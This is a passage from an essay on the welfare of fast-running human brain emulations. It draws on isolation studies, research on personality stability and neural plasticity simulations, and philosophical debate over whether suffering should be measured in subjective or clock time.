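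Therapists now use a mild form of sensory deprivation as a treatment. The patient floats in a dark, quiet tank of warm, very salty water, typically for an hour. Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues tested a single session on 50 people with anxiety or stress disorders, most of whom were also depressed (*Examining the short-term anxiolytic and antidepressant effect of Floatation-REST*, 2018). *A randomized controlled safety and feasibility trial of floatation-REST* reports that in studies like this, one session eased anxiety and depression for more than two days. That trial offered six sessions to 75 anxious and depressed people, and those who floated attended 85 to 89% of their sessions. Jonsson and Kjellgren compared 25 people who had twelve sessions with 25 on a waiting list (*Promising effects of treatment with flotation-REST*, 2016).

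Expectation probably helps here too, because patients come hoping to relax, and comparing them with people on a waiting list can't rule out that effect. They also know the session will end within the hour. So the flotation results don't contradict the McGill ones, and they are weak evidence of how an emulation would react to a week in the dark without knowing when anyone would come back.

### Solitary confinement

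Prisoners in solitary confinement usually spend 22 to 24 hours a day alone in a cell. They lose company and activity more than light and sound. Researchers can't assign prisoners to solitary at random, and those who go there already differ from other prisoners. *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement* (Giguère, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of 163,414 prisoners in which those with a mental disorder had 1.62 times the odds of being in solitary. Anyone who simply compared prisoners in solitary with other prisoners would therefore blame solitary for some illnesses that began earlier.

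In *One Year Longitudinal Study of the Psychological Effects of Administrative Segregation*, O'Keefe, Klebe and colleagues (2010) tried to avoid this problem by testing the same men repeatedly. They studied 247 prisoners in Colorado who were held in solitary, in ordinary prisons or in a psychiatric prison. About every three months for a year, the men answered questionnaires on anxiety, depression, psychosis and other symptoms, and took short cognitive tests.

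All the groups improved slightly, mostly between the first two tests, and then stayed about the same, although the researchers had expected the men in solitary to get worse. Roughly 20% of the men improved over the year and 7% got worse. The men in solitary had more symptoms than ordinary adults, but they already had them when the study began, and so did most of the comparison groups.

Critics attacked the study. Haney (2018), in *The Psychological Effects of Solitary Confinement*, dismissed such findings as not credible. Grassian (2010), in *“Fatal Flaws” in the Colorado Solitary Confinement Study*, argued that prisoners have good reason to hide weakness, especially from researchers who say they want to know how well prisoners are adjusting. He also cited the prison's own records, which listed 37 psychiatric emergencies among 59 mentally ill men in solitary and three among 33 in ordinary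 prisons. The rate per man was about seven times higher in solitary.

O'Keefe, in *Reflections on Colorado's Administrative Segregation Study*, replied in 2017 that her team had counted emergencies too broadly, including some where a prisoner had hallucinated only in the past. One man with a long history of self-harm also had many of the emergencies. The gap between men in solitary and those outside is smaller if one counts men instead of emergencies. Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues (2020), in *Shedding Light on "the Hole"*, reported that 20% of the mentally ill men in solitary harmed themselves or thought about it, compared with 8% of those outside.

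A less heated criticism, that the comparison group had also been isolated, may matter more. Men in both groups had waited in segregation cells for the hearings that decided where they would go, and some later moved in or out of solitary. This overlap would tend to hide any harm. Conditions in Colorado were also better than in many prisons, since men could earn televisions and extra family visits. The study is fair evidence that many prisoners can get through a year like that without steadily getting worse, but poor evidence about an emulation with no television, visitors or guards.

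Luigi and colleagues combined five studies, with 4,517 prisoners in all. They measured the effect of solitary as

d = (average symptoms in solitary − average symptoms in other prisoners) / standard deviation

and found a d of 0.45. If symptoms follow a bell curve, the average prisoner in solitary has more of them than about 67% of other prisoners. When the team left out a study made up entirely of mentally ill prisoners, d rose to 0.51, so earlier illness probably doesn't account for the whole effect. Prisoners who got so ill that staff moved them out of solitary may be missing from some of the studies, in which case the true effect is larger.

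The figures for self-harm are more alarming. Giguère and colleagues describe a study of 134,188 people in New York jails in which those who had been in disciplinary confinement had ten times the odds of harming themselves. Some of that difference may arise because people in crisis are more likely to break rules and be put in solitary.

Researchers know little about how harm builds up over time. In Louisiana prisons, each 90-day stay in disciplinary confinement raised the odds of later self-harm by only about 3%. That may mean much of the damage happens early, or that the prisoners most at risk had already left.

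### People who chose to be shut in

From June 2010 to November 2011, six men lived in a sealed 550-cubic-metre chamber in Moscow to simulate a flight to Mars. During the 520-day study, known as Mars-500, they ran experiments and dealt with simulated emergencies, delayed messages and a mock landing. In *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*, Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014) gave the men weekly questionnaires on mood and conflict and a three-minute test of attention, and recorded their sleep with wrist monitors.

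Nobody left early, and the crew's average mood scores were good, but only two of the six got through without disturbance. One man reported symptoms of depression in 93% of the weeks, though they were usually slight. Another slept badly for months, felt exhausted and made most of the crew's errors on the attention test. Two others drifted from the normal sleep pattern, one of them to a 25-hour day. The men reported conflicts with mission control five times as often as with each other.

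Some of the crew may have hidden their troubles. Three men reported no symptoms of depression on any of 74 weekly forms. The man who reported the most distress had scored lowest on a pre-mission test of how much people try to make a good impression.

The 105-day pilot for Mars-500 hardly changed its crew's stress or sleep, according to *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System*. The difference between the pilot and the full mission may be due to length, but with six men in each crew, it may also be due to personality.

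Antarctic winter crews face danger and can't leave for months. *Psychological Hibernation in Antarctica* lists monotony, a lack of privacy and seeing the same few people among the main sources of stress. Crews often report poor sleep, headaches, low mood and fading motivation, a pattern that *Proximity measurements for objective assessments of crew cohesion* (2026) calls winter-over syndrome. In *Social interactions in isolated, confined, and extreme environments* (2026), a crew wore sensors for ten months to record who spent time near whom. The crew split into subgroups and grew more suspicious of one another, even though they lived close together.

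Cave stays have gone better. In spring 2021, the Deep Time project took a group into a French cave for 40 days without clocks, sunlight or news. *Ultrasound assessments of organs and blood vessels* describes the cave as damp and cold, at 10 °C, and says the 14 people it studied had to fetch water and explore. According to Gizmodo, most guessed when they came out that about 30 days had passed, and one guessed 23. The Associated Press's *Out of the cave* (2021) reports that two-thirds wanted to stay a little longer to finish their group projects.

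The Spanish athlete Beatriz Flamini spent 500 days alone in a cave with almost no outside contact. Scientific American's *Did Time Tick Slower for a Woman Who Spent 500 Days Alone* reports that she came out grinning in April 2023 and had expected more time to finish her book. She is the clearest counterexample to the claim that a year alone would drive anyone mad, but very few people would volunteer for it.

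### Which of these problems an emulation would share

Lack of control would carry over most directly to an emulation. Flamini and the McGill students could stop when they liked, but an emulation on a computer that somebody else runs would be as unable to leave as a prisoner in a cell. A prisoner can shout for a guard, but if an operator took five minutes to answer a call for help, an emulation running a thousand times faster than a brain would experience a wait of about three and a half days.

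Other hardships of prison and polar life would matter less. An emulation can't freeze, and an isolated one has no violent neighbours. Luigi and colleagues think abusive staff and poor medical care account for some of the harm in prisons, and an emulation might escape both. But it might fear that someone would delete or alter it.

Isolation would also disrupt an emulation's sleep if it needed sleep, as a faithful copy presumably would. Without daylight, the human body clock runs on a cycle of around 24.5 hours, according to a summary of early cave research in *34th Annual Meeting of the Society for Light Treatment and Biological Rhythms*. Simulated daylight should prevent that drift, though the man who couldn't sleep on Mars-500 had a regular schedule.

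An emulation would also inherit any mental illness the original person had. Mapping a brain's wiring currently requires a dead brain, so the first people scanned might well be old or ill. Doane's observations of bandaged patients suggest that old people cope less well with losing their sight, even briefly.

Crews on simulated Mars missions are at the other extreme. Space agencies picked the six men of Mars-500 for their health and skills and trained them together. In an earlier experiment at the same institute, the groups hadn't trained together, and one man left on day 63, probably because of a quarrel at a New Year's party. Results from chosen crews are a reasonable guide to how an emulation would behave only if its makers choose the person they scan just as carefully.

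### Who copes

On Mars-500, lasting differences between the men accounted for an average of 55% of the variation in their answers. Most of these differences appeared early, and a man who started out tired or cheerful tended to stay that way. In the deprivation experiments, anxious people and those prone to hallucinations had more strange experiences. The Colorado team also looked at mental illness, personality and past trauma, but found nothing that strongly predicted which prisoners would get worse.

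Circumstances seem to matter as much as temperament. The people who did best had chosen their isolation, knew why they were there and had something to do. No study here varied these conditions one at a time over months, so we can't say which matters most.

If reactions to isolation are stable, engineers could learn a good deal by isolating one copy of an emulation for a few simulated weeks before isolating another for longer. One objection is that the test copy would also be a person and might suffer badly.

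### Leaving an emulation alone overnight

At a thousandfold speed-up, even the longest of these stays would fit between one afternoon and the next morning:

| Experience | Model time | Outside time at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Flotation session | 1 hour | 3.6 seconds |
| Orne and Scheibe's room | 4 hours | 14 seconds |
| Longest McGill stays | 6 days | 8 minutes 38 seconds |
| Deep Time | 40 days | 58 minutes |
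| Antarctic winter | 10 months | about 7 hours |
| Colorado study | 1 year | 8 hours 46 minutes |
| Flamini's cave | 500 days | 12 hours |
| Mars-500 | 520 days | 12 hours 29 minutes |

Suppose a fault disconnects the emulation from its virtual world soon after the operator goes home at six in the evening. By nine the next morning, the emulation has spent about 20 months with nothing to see or hear. Nobody has ever put a person through anything like that. Even a ten-minute fault would last about a week for the emulation, and the McGill students were hallucinating within days.

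The harm would come from isolation, though, not speed. Everyone in these studies had a brain running at ordinary speed, so the results can't show what running faster does. If the scaling argument is right, an emulation that began to hallucinate after two days of model time at a thousandfold speed-up would also do so at ordinary speed.

Speed makes the accident more likely because it leaves people little time to notice. A guard who checks a cell every half hour sees the prisoner 48 times a day, but an operator who checked a fast emulation as often would see it about once every three weeks of its life.

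The checks would therefore have to be automatic. Asking the emulation how it felt might not be enough, since some prisoners and crew members probably hid their distress. The attention test from Mars-500 detected the sleepless man's lapses, and an emulation could take the same three-minute test in less than a fifth of a second of outside time. A simpler safeguard would be to pause the program whenever the emulation had gone an hour of model time, or 3.6 seconds of outside time, without input.

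## Memory, learning and personality over very long subjective lives

An emulation that runs a thousand times faster than a brain lives through 1,000 years of simulated time in one calendar year. It would reach 122 years, the longest human life on record, in about 45 days. There is no direct evidence of how a mind changes beyond that age. Studies of personality follow people for about sixty years at most, and simulations of learning networks usually cover a day or less. Some of those networks fail within an hour, so an emulation with badly copied learning rules might break down long before its personality had time to change.

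### Dangers that follow different clocks

Some dangers build up with model time and others with outside time. If one kind strikes a times per simulated year and the other b times per outside year, then over T years of model time at a speed-up factor of k, the expected number of strikes is

aT + bT/k

The risk of floods, bankrupt owners and changes in the law depends on how much time passes outside the emulation. If such an event threatens a data centre once a century on average, an emulation that lives for a thousand years at ordinary speed should expect ten of them. At a thousandfold speed-up, those thousand years take one outside year, and the chance of meeting such an event is about 1%. Hanson points out that very slow retired emulations cost little to run, but their civilisation may become unstable before they have experienced much.

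Running the emulation a thousand times faster might hardly change the number of hardware faults per simulated year. A chip wears out at the same rate whatever it computes, so each one would fail less often in simulated time, but the earlier estimates imply that the speed-up needs roughly 350 to 1,050 times as many processors. If 5% of ten million processors failed each year, one would fail about every minute, or every 17 hours of simulated time, and the system would have to recover without losing any of the emulation's state.

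Changes in memory, learning and personality depend on model time, so a higher speed only makes them arrive sooner by the outside clock.

### How a small error adds up

Suppose a slightly wrong learning rule shifts a trait such as patience by 0.01 standard deviations per simulated year, where the standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another. If the shift is always in the same direction, it adds up to 10 standard deviations in a millennium. On a bell curve, the most extreme of eight billion people would be only about six standard deviations from the average. If the direction is random each year, the typical total after a millennium is 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.3 standard deviations, which friends might not notice.

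Both figures assume that nothing pulls the trait back. If x is the shift so far, b is the yearly push and τ is the time the trait takes to recover from a disturbance, then

dx/dt = b − x/τ

and x settles at bτ. With a push of 0.01 a year and a recovery time of 20 years, patience shifts by 0.2 standard deviations and then stays there, even after a millennium. A steady error is therefore harmless or disastrous depending on whether something corrects it. In people, genes, habits, families and jobs may all help to hold personality in place. An emulation might lack some of these.

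### Personality over sixty years

Researchers look for this kind of pull by testing the same people at two ages and calculating a correlation. It is 1 if the scores at the two ages match perfectly in relative terms, and 0 if the early scores are no guide to the later ones. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, which covers measures of people's willingness to take risks, uses a model that can be written as

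r(t) = R(1 − c + c sᵗ)

R is the reliability of the test, c is the share of the differences between people that can change, and s is the fraction of that share that survives each year. If everything can change, c is 1 and the correlation eventually falls to zero. Otherwise it levels off at R(1 − c).

Harris, Brett and colleagues (2016), in *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, list the results of several long studies and add their own:

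| First test | Second test | Correlations for different traits |
|---|---|---|
| About age 47 | Age 77 | 0.28 to 0.74 |
| Age 6 to 12 | About 40 years later | 0.00 to 0.29 |
| Age 22 | Age 67 | 0.19 to 0.38 |
| Age 5 to 7 | Age 55 to 62 | 0.16 to 0.38 |
| Age 14 | Age 77 | None significant |

The results depend on participants' starting age as well as the time between tests. The highest correlations come from men who were already middle-aged at the first test, so an emulation of a fifty-year-old might change more slowly than one of a teenager.

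In the longest study, teachers in Scotland rated 1,208 pupils on six traits, such as perseverance and stability of moods. More than sixty years later, Harris and colleagues traced 635 of them. The 174 who took part rated themselves, and a friend or relative also rated them. A more complex analysis, which allowed for differences between raters, did find that stability of moods persisted to some extent. The simple correlations probably make personality look less stable than it is, because different people rated the participants at each age and each trait had only one five-point question.

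People's average scores on five broad personality traits also change over the lifespan. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) combined eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in four countries and found that these changes were about as large as those in life satisfaction, income and self-esteem, and often larger. A separate sample of 887 Americans expected personality to change less than nearly everything else it was compared with.

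We cannot predict from these studies how a personality would change over a millennium. Suppose a trait has a correlation of 0.3 after 50 years. If the correlation falls by the same proportion in every further half-century, it will be below 0.001 after 300 years, and the original person's score will be useless for predicting the emulation's. If it has already levelled off, a faint resemblance will last indefinitely. Human lives are too short to show which would happen. The studies do show that a person can remain sane while their personality changes a great deal, so drift need not lead to a breakdown.

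### Where a thousand years of memories would go

Running out of storage is probably not the main problem. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated that an adult's long-term memory holds about a billion bits. If that takes fifty years to build up, a thousand years would add 20 billion bits. Even if each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses stored only one bit, they could hold 8,500 times that amount.

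This comparison is too generous, because memories share synapses and can interfere with one another. *Emergence and maintenance of modularity in neural networks* (2024) calculates the capacity of a model in which each memory is a separate group of neurons. With 100 neurons, the model could hold at most 33 memories, and needed 66 inhibitory neurons to keep them apart. The human cortex has roughly 16 billion neurons, about a fifth of them inhibitory. At two inhibitory neurons per memory, the cortex could hold 1.6 billion memories, or more than 4,000 for every day of a millennium. Going from 100 neurons to a human cortex is a very large extrapolation, though, and real memories overlap, unlike those in the model.

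A network's learning rule determines what happens when its memory is full. In John Hopfield's 1982 model, a network of N neurons can store about 0.14N random patterns, and adding many more makes nearly all of them unrecoverable. If synapses have a maximum strength, new memories can instead gradually overwrite old ones, which looks more like human forgetting. An eight-hundred-year-old emulation might therefore think clearly but remember almost nothing of its life before the scan.

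Memories also have to survive changes in the tissue that holds them. In 2013 Ziv and colleagues reported recordings from the hippocampus, a region that helps form memories, in mice that explored the same place repeatedly for weeks. The groups of neurons that represented the place on any two days overlapped by only 15 to 25%, but the overlap was enough to work out where the mouse was. An operator who compared an emulation's neural activity with last month's would find large differences even if nothing was wrong.

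*Long-term memory stabilized by noise-induced rehearsal* (Wei and Koulakov, 2012) suggests how memories could last for decades even though the synapses that store them do not. A network's connections shape the random activity passing through it, so this activity carries traces of every stored pattern. Under certain learning rules, these traces strengthen all the patterns, including ones the network never fully recalls. An idle brain would then be maintaining its memories, and engineers who removed random activity from an emulation to save computation might make it forgetful.

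Repeated recall can also damage other memories. In the toy model of *Pavlov Learning Machines* (2022), each retrieval strengthens the retrieved memory, and a network that gets stuck on one pattern eventually erases all the others. An emulation with a similar learning rule might lose memories this way if it did one narrow job for centuries or brooded on a single loss. Brains must have some protection against this, since people who do repetitive work for forty years don't forget their families.

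### When learning runs away

Learning by strengthening connections between neurons that fire together can become unstable, because stronger connections make the neurons fire together more, which strengthens the connections again. Zenke and Gerstner (2017), in *Hebbian plasticity requires compensatory processes on multiple timescales*, compare this to the shriek when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. Something has to counteract this feedback quickly.

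One of the rules they discuss makes it harder for a neuron's synapses to strengthen if the neuron has recently been busy. For a neuron with one synapse and constant input, the rule reduces to

dr/dt = r(r − m²)/T

Here r is the neuron's firing rate and m is its recent average rate, both as multiples of a target, and T is the time learning takes. If r rises to 1.01 while m is still 1, then r − m² is 0.01 and the rate keeps climbing. Once m has also reached 1.01, m² is 1.0201, so r − m² is negative and the rate falls back. If m lags behind r with a time constant τ, small disturbances die out only when τ is shorter than T, meaning that the stabiliser has to react faster than the synapse learns.

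Zenke, Hennequin and Gerstner (2013), in *Synaptic Plasticity in Neural Networks Needs Homeostasis with a Fast Rate Detector*, tested this in a network of 25,000 neurons with a learning rule that fits experiments on real synapses. They ran it for up to 24 hours of model time and varied how quickly the stabiliser responded. It had to respond within seconds to minutes. When it was slower, the firing rate exploded in less than an hour, and when it was very fast, the network tended to fall silent.

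The stabilisers that biologists have measured are much slower. Zenke and Gerstner describe neurons in a dish that took about 24 hours to return to their usual firing rate after a chemical disturbance. *Models of Metaplasticity* gives two to three days for neurons in the visual cortex of living animals after a sudden loss of input. Zenke and Gerstner think any published figure for the required speed could be wrong by a factor of 5 or 10, but probably not by 100. A day is 1,440 times as long as a minute, so an error of that size would not close the gap. Zenke and Gerstner conclude that brains also have faster stabilisers, perhaps including one that weakens a neuron's other synapses when the neuron fires very rapidly.

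Running an emulation faster doesn't widen this gap, because τ and T shrink together. But engineers could copy every process that biologists have measured and still leave out the one that keeps the network stable.

An emulation that works well for its first day could still fail later. When Zenke and colleagues slowed the learning, some networks that should have been stable failed after 22 hours. They could prevent these late failures by starting from the synapses of a stable run or by lowering the maximum strength of a synapse. They suspected that the network had spontaneously developed some new structure. An hour-long test would have missed these failures, and a day-long test might miss others that take a year or a century to appear.

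### Longer runs with learning switched on

A more detailed model gives some grounds for optimism. In *Assemblies, synapse clustering, and network topology interact with plasticity*, Ecker, Egas Santander and colleagues (2025) simulated 211,712 neurons of rat cortex, including their branches. Synapses changed according to how much calcium entered them, and the model had no added stabiliser. Firing rates stayed steady, and most of the learning happened in the first minute or two. When started in an overexcited state, with neurons firing in synchronised bursts, the model returned to normal within a minute.

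This suggests that the runaway problem may partly come from simplified learning rules. But the run covered only ten minutes of model time and used 2.35 million processor-core hours. At the same rate, a full day would take about 340 million. The late failures in the simpler network took more than a hundred times the length of this run to appear.

Several learning rules may also keep one another in check. In *Memory by a thousand rules*, Confavreux, Harrington and colleagues (2025) used an automated search to find thousands of sets of four rules that kept a network stable. Each set had one rule for each type of connection between excitatory and inhibitory neurons. Most of the rules were unstable on their own. An emulation could therefore fail if engineers copied three rules well and the fourth badly.

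A stable network can still lose its memories. According to *Memory by accident*, many different patterns of synaptic strength can make a network equally stable, and its past inputs determine which pattern it reaches. A long-running emulation could move from one stable pattern to another and lose much of what made it a particular person, while its average firing rates stayed normal.

In *Plastic Arbor*, Luboeinski, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) taught a network of 2,000 neurons a pattern, waited eight hours of model time and then stimulated half of the neurons that had learned it. The other half became active too, so the network had kept the memory. Instead of simulating every spike in those eight hours, the researchers saved the state of the synapses, calculated only the slow chemistry in long time steps, and then returned to the full simulation. That shortcut works for an idle network, but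 it would skip a person's thoughts during the interval.

When the model was run in different simulation programs, single synapses behaved almost identically, but the full networks matched only in their general behaviour, partly because complex activity amplified small differences between the programs. Moving an emulation to new software might therefore change how it develops, even if every component passes its tests.

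Brains also grow and remove synapses, but few long simulations include this. *A flexible framework for structural plasticity in GPU-accelerated sparse spiking neural networks* (2025) explains that such changes happen over hours or days, so simulating them requires a lot of computation. *Rewiring of adult neural networks* (2026) lists the interaction between rewiring and other kinds of learning as an open problem.

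These are the main runs, including a 12-hour one from *Emergent functions of noise-driven spontaneous activity* (2025) and a four-hour one from the study that calculated memory capacity:

| Neurons | Model time | Outside time at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| 100 | 12 hours | 43 seconds |
| 2,000 | 8 hours, mostly without spikes | 29 seconds |
| 1,000 | 4 hours | 14 seconds |
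| 211,712, in detail | 10 minutes | 0.6 seconds |

The longest simulations with changing synapses cover a period that a fast emulation would live through in under a minute and a half. An accelerated chip has simulated cortex for more than a year of model time, but its synapses were fixed, so it doesn't show how learning would change a network over that long.

### Errors that act like a drug

Learning rules could also be wrong in ways that leave the network stable. The 2026 online assessment that put the limit for a human emulation at about five times life speed compares such errors to long-term drug use. Some people can still think and speak after losing a large amount of brain tissue, which suggests that moment-to-moment thinking is fairly robust, but small chemical changes can noticeably affect learning and mood. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair the formation of new memories,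 and common antidepressants change how people process emotion. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might therefore be coherent and recognisable but learn and react to setbacks differently, and slowly become someone else.

The comparison is persuasive as a warning, but it doesn't show how large the changes would be. The assessment also mentions COMT, a gene that affects how quickly the brain breaks down dopamine. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, cite research that associates one version of the gene with better working memory. But they also note that hundreds of genetic differences affect intelligence, each only slightly. One small chemical error might therefore not matter much, though many together could.

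A wrong learning rule would be worse than a drug in one respect. Someone who reacts badly to a sedative can usually taper off it and recover, but the emulation would run under the wrong rule for a thousand subjective years. According to the assessment, wrong rules might also push an emulation into states that no living brain can reach, with symptoms that nobody could predict from medical experience. Linssen and Koene likewise warn that cheap, low-fidelity emulations might develop mental disorders that don't exist in nature.

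### Whether old minds have to stiffen

Hanson predicts a subtler decline, in which ems grow inflexible and retire within a few centuries. He expects them to be most productive at a subjective age of fifty or more, depending on the job. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of Hanson's book, mentions that instead of retiring at a slow speed, an em could store itself and wake from time to time to see what has changed.

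One argument is that complex systems adapt to one environment and then have difficulty adapting to another. Old people often learn more slowly, but their brains have aged physically as well as gained experience, and an emulation needn't copy the physical ageing. Ageing synapses also keep changing. *Impaired axon regeneration and heightened synaptic dynamics* reports that in the injured cortex of aged mammals, nerve fibres regrow poorly but synapses are more changeable. This is only indirect evidence, since injury may have caused some of the difference.

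Artificial neural networks offer a better test, because they gain experience without aging. In 2024 Dohare and colleagues trained standard networks on long sequences of image-recognition tasks. In one experiment, accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th task, about the same as a much simpler network. This supports Hanson's view that experience alone can make a system less able to learn. But the researchers largely prevented the decline by continually resetting a few of the least-used units. Brains also replace connections, so an emulation might have some natural protection, or engineers might be able to add it.

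The network that Zenke and colleagues simulated could also become rigid. In stable runs, its synapses ended up either at zero or at their maximum strength. When the team added a slow decay of synaptic strength, the strengths spread out around a middle value instead, which left synapses room to strengthen or weaken. Whether an old emulation grows rigid may therefore depend on details of its learning rules that nobody has measured over such long periods.

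Speed could help an emulation stay employable. Hanson notes that ems slower than a thousand times human speed would see their jobs change before their careers ended. If the economy doubled every month, as it might in his scenario, an em running at a thousand times human speed would experience about 83 years between doublings. It would have less to adapt to per subjective year than a slower em. An em that couldn't learn a new trade would be unemployed, but that wouldn't make it insane.

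### Saved copies, rest and check-ups

Hanson thinks emulated minds could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes, or every 0.3 seconds of outside time at a thousandfold speed-up. If a copy takes 2 petabytes, keeping all of them for one subjective year would require about 210,000 petabytes. Keeping one copy from each year of a subjective millennium would require only 2,000 petabytes. An operator could save frequently but keep only a few of the older copies from each period.

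Saved copies protect well against sudden failures. If a seizure destroys an emulation's memories, the operator can restore it from a copy made a few minutes earlier. Copies protect less well against drift, because it may be unclear which copy was the last good one, and restoring one from a century earlier deletes everything the person has lived through since. If a faulty learning rule caused the drift, the restored emulation will probably drift again unless engineers correct the rule.

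An operator could avoid long lives by using short-lived copies. Hanson expects such copies to do most em work, often on tasks that take about a subjective hour, and then end or retire. Each copy starts from the same well-tested state, so a thousand years of work can be done without any one mind living that long. But these copies pass on nothing they learn, and the *Reason* reviewer doubts that fully aware copies would accept being ended so calmly.

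An emulation has to rest in model time, while the program is running. Pausing the program saves electricity, but nothing in the emulated brain changes, so nothing recovers. Wei and Koulakov's theory implies that idle activity maintains memories. If it does, and sleep does too, an owner who cut them to get more work out of an emulation would put its memories at risk.

Linssen and Koene propose a broad set of tests to catch slow changes, covering memory, planning, language, social understanding and movement, along with measurements of the network itself. They recommend testing soon after the upload, because losing a biological body may itself change someone's personality and goals. The aim is to match the original person, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should still have dyslexia.

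Repeated personality tests can detect small changes. A questionnaire with a reliability of 0.8 has a typical error of about 0.45 standard deviations. If an emulation took one every simulated year and the errors were independent, a steady drift of 0.01 standard deviations a year would become detectable after about 46 tests. By then the trait would have moved by less than half a standard deviation, and 17 days would have passed outside. The emulation might remember its old answers, so the operator could also wake a saved copy from the first year and give both minds the same new test.

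The emulation can also talk with a human psychologist if it slows to ordinary speed. One hour-long interview per simulated year reduces the average speed-up from 1,000 to about 900, and one per simulated month reduces it to about 420.

People who check on the emulation every eight hours, or about every 11 months of model time, can catch the slow drift in patience. They would miss runaway learning like that in Zenke's network, which took less than an hour of model time. Only automatic monitoring, which would also protect an isolated emulation, could catch that in time.

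## Whether experienced time and suffering scale with speed

If functionalists are right about consciousness, an emulation running a thousand times faster than a brain would live through a thousand years of experience in one year. Some rival theories imply that it would behave the same way but experience nothing. Even philosophers who agree that it would be conscious disagree about whether an hour of its pain, measured by an outside clock, should count morally as one hour of suffering or as about 42 days.

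### Whether anyone would live through the thousand years

Functionalists hold that a mind's experiences depend on how its parts affect one another, whatever those parts are made of. An emulation copies these effects, so on this view it should have the experiences the original mind would have had. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively proposes that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious, and that running the same computation in half the time produces the same amount and quality of experience.

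The philosopher David Chalmers supports functionalism with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace a man's neurons one at a time with chips that send the same signals at the same moments, so his behavior doesn't change. If his experience slowly faded, he would be badly wrong about his own mind while otherwise reasoning normally. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would have ended it. Chalmers finds both outcomes implausible and concludes that the man would stay conscious. A functionalist could extend the argument to speed. If engineers then sped up the man's brain, body and surroundings together by 1% at a time, about 700 steps would make them a thousand times faster, and he would notice nothing at any step.

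The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory implies that an emulation on an ordinary computer would have almost no consciousness. The theory identifies consciousness with physical cause and effect inside a system, and measures how much the whole system does that its separate parts could not. A brain scores highly because its neurons constantly influence one another in both directions, while an ordinary processor scores very low because each transistor affects only a few others. The score depends on the wiring, so changing the program or running it faster would not raise it. But a machine whose circuits physically imitate neurons and their connections might be conscious. Chalmers's surgery preserves the brain's network of connections, so a follower of Tononi could accept its result and still deny that a program on graphics processors feels anything.

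Another neuroscientist, Anil Seth, suspects that consciousness depends on being alive. On his account, the brain's most basic task is to keep the body alive, and feelings help it do so. Living cells continually rebuild themselves, which computer chips don't do. An emulation could model metabolism, but on this view the model wouldn't be alive, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. Functionalists reply that a simulated calculator gives real answers, and that a mind is more like a calculator than a storm.

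Tests of sanity can't settle the dispute. If a psychologist asks a fast emulation whether the last century felt long, the program determines the answer, and all these theories predict the same one. They also predict the same simulated brain activity and stress hormone levels. An emulation could therefore pass every test of memory, reasoning and mood without anyone learning whether it had experiences.

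Bostrom and Shulman object that, under integrated information theory, a system could talk about consciousness in the usual way while having almost none. They think a good theory of consciousness should help explain why people talk about it. Tononi's followers start from what experience is like and ask what kind of physical system could have it. Measurements may not decide between the two approaches. Caitlin Lienkaemper of the McGovern Institute points out that even a theory that correctly predicted results in human brains might not work for machines.

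Experts who answered the survey in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) gave a median probability of 90% that digital minds are possible in principle. People who study digital minds may be more open to the idea than other researchers, so this figure is only a rough guide.

An emulation without experiences might still have interests. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that a being's life can go well or badly for it even if it isn't conscious. On that view, an emulation that felt nothing might still be worse off if it wanted to leave a simulated room and couldn't.

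### The case for counting model time

Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, ask how to measure a four-year prison sentence for an upload. At a speed-up factor of 1,000, four years by the outside clock would be 4,000 years of model time, while four years of model time would be over in about 35 hours. They also ask whether a doctor should treat a fast mind's pain before a human's, because each second of delay means more pain for the fast mind. They propose the principle that subjective duration is what counts but don't argue for it.

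Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, apply the same idea to happiness. For a mind that experiences thousands of subjective years in a calendar year, they think the benefit of living longer should be measured in subjective time. If so, a fast emulation could benefit or be harmed far more in a year than any human.

*Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), by the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen, describes a thought experiment that convinces many people that suffering should be measured in experienced time rather than clock time. Tiny probes record all the neural activity in a woman called Simone from birth to death. Engineers then use the recordings to simulate her life several times. One run takes less than an hour and another takes decades, but each copy has the same experiences in the same order and can't tell how fast she is running. It seems natural to say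 that all the copies suffer equally, and if they do, clock time is the wrong measure of their suffering.

Lee (2013) makes a similar point in *Subjective Duration* by asking you to choose between an hour of pain with your brain running at its normal speed and an hour with all its processes running twice as fast. The faster hour would be just like two ordinary hours of the same pain, so most people would choose the hour at normal speed.

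### Mogensen's case for clock time

Mogensen rejects the conclusion that people draw from Simone's copies. He measures how long pain lasts by an ideal clock that travels with the sufferer. For an emulation, that would be a clock beside the computer rather than one in its virtual world. By his measure, pain that lasts an hour on the clock beside the computer is one hour of pain, even if the emulation runs a thousand times faster than a brain.

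He accepts that the copies go through the same experiences, but asks what it means to say that they can't be told apart. To compare two lives, we have to match their moments. If we match them by the outside clock, we can easily tell the copies apart, because one may be at school when another is on her deathbed. If we match them by subjective time, we have already assumed that subjective time is what matters.

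We might instead say that two experiences are equally bad if there is any way to match their moments so that the sufferer could never tell them apart. Mogensen answers with a mind that has no memory beyond a few milliseconds and feels a constant pain. In one case the pain lasts one second, and in another it lasts two. We can match each moment t of the short pain with a moment of the long one by the rule

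f(t) = 2t

If two pains feel identical at each matched moment but one lasts longer, the longer one is surely worse. Being unable to tell two pains apart moment by moment therefore doesn't make them equally bad.

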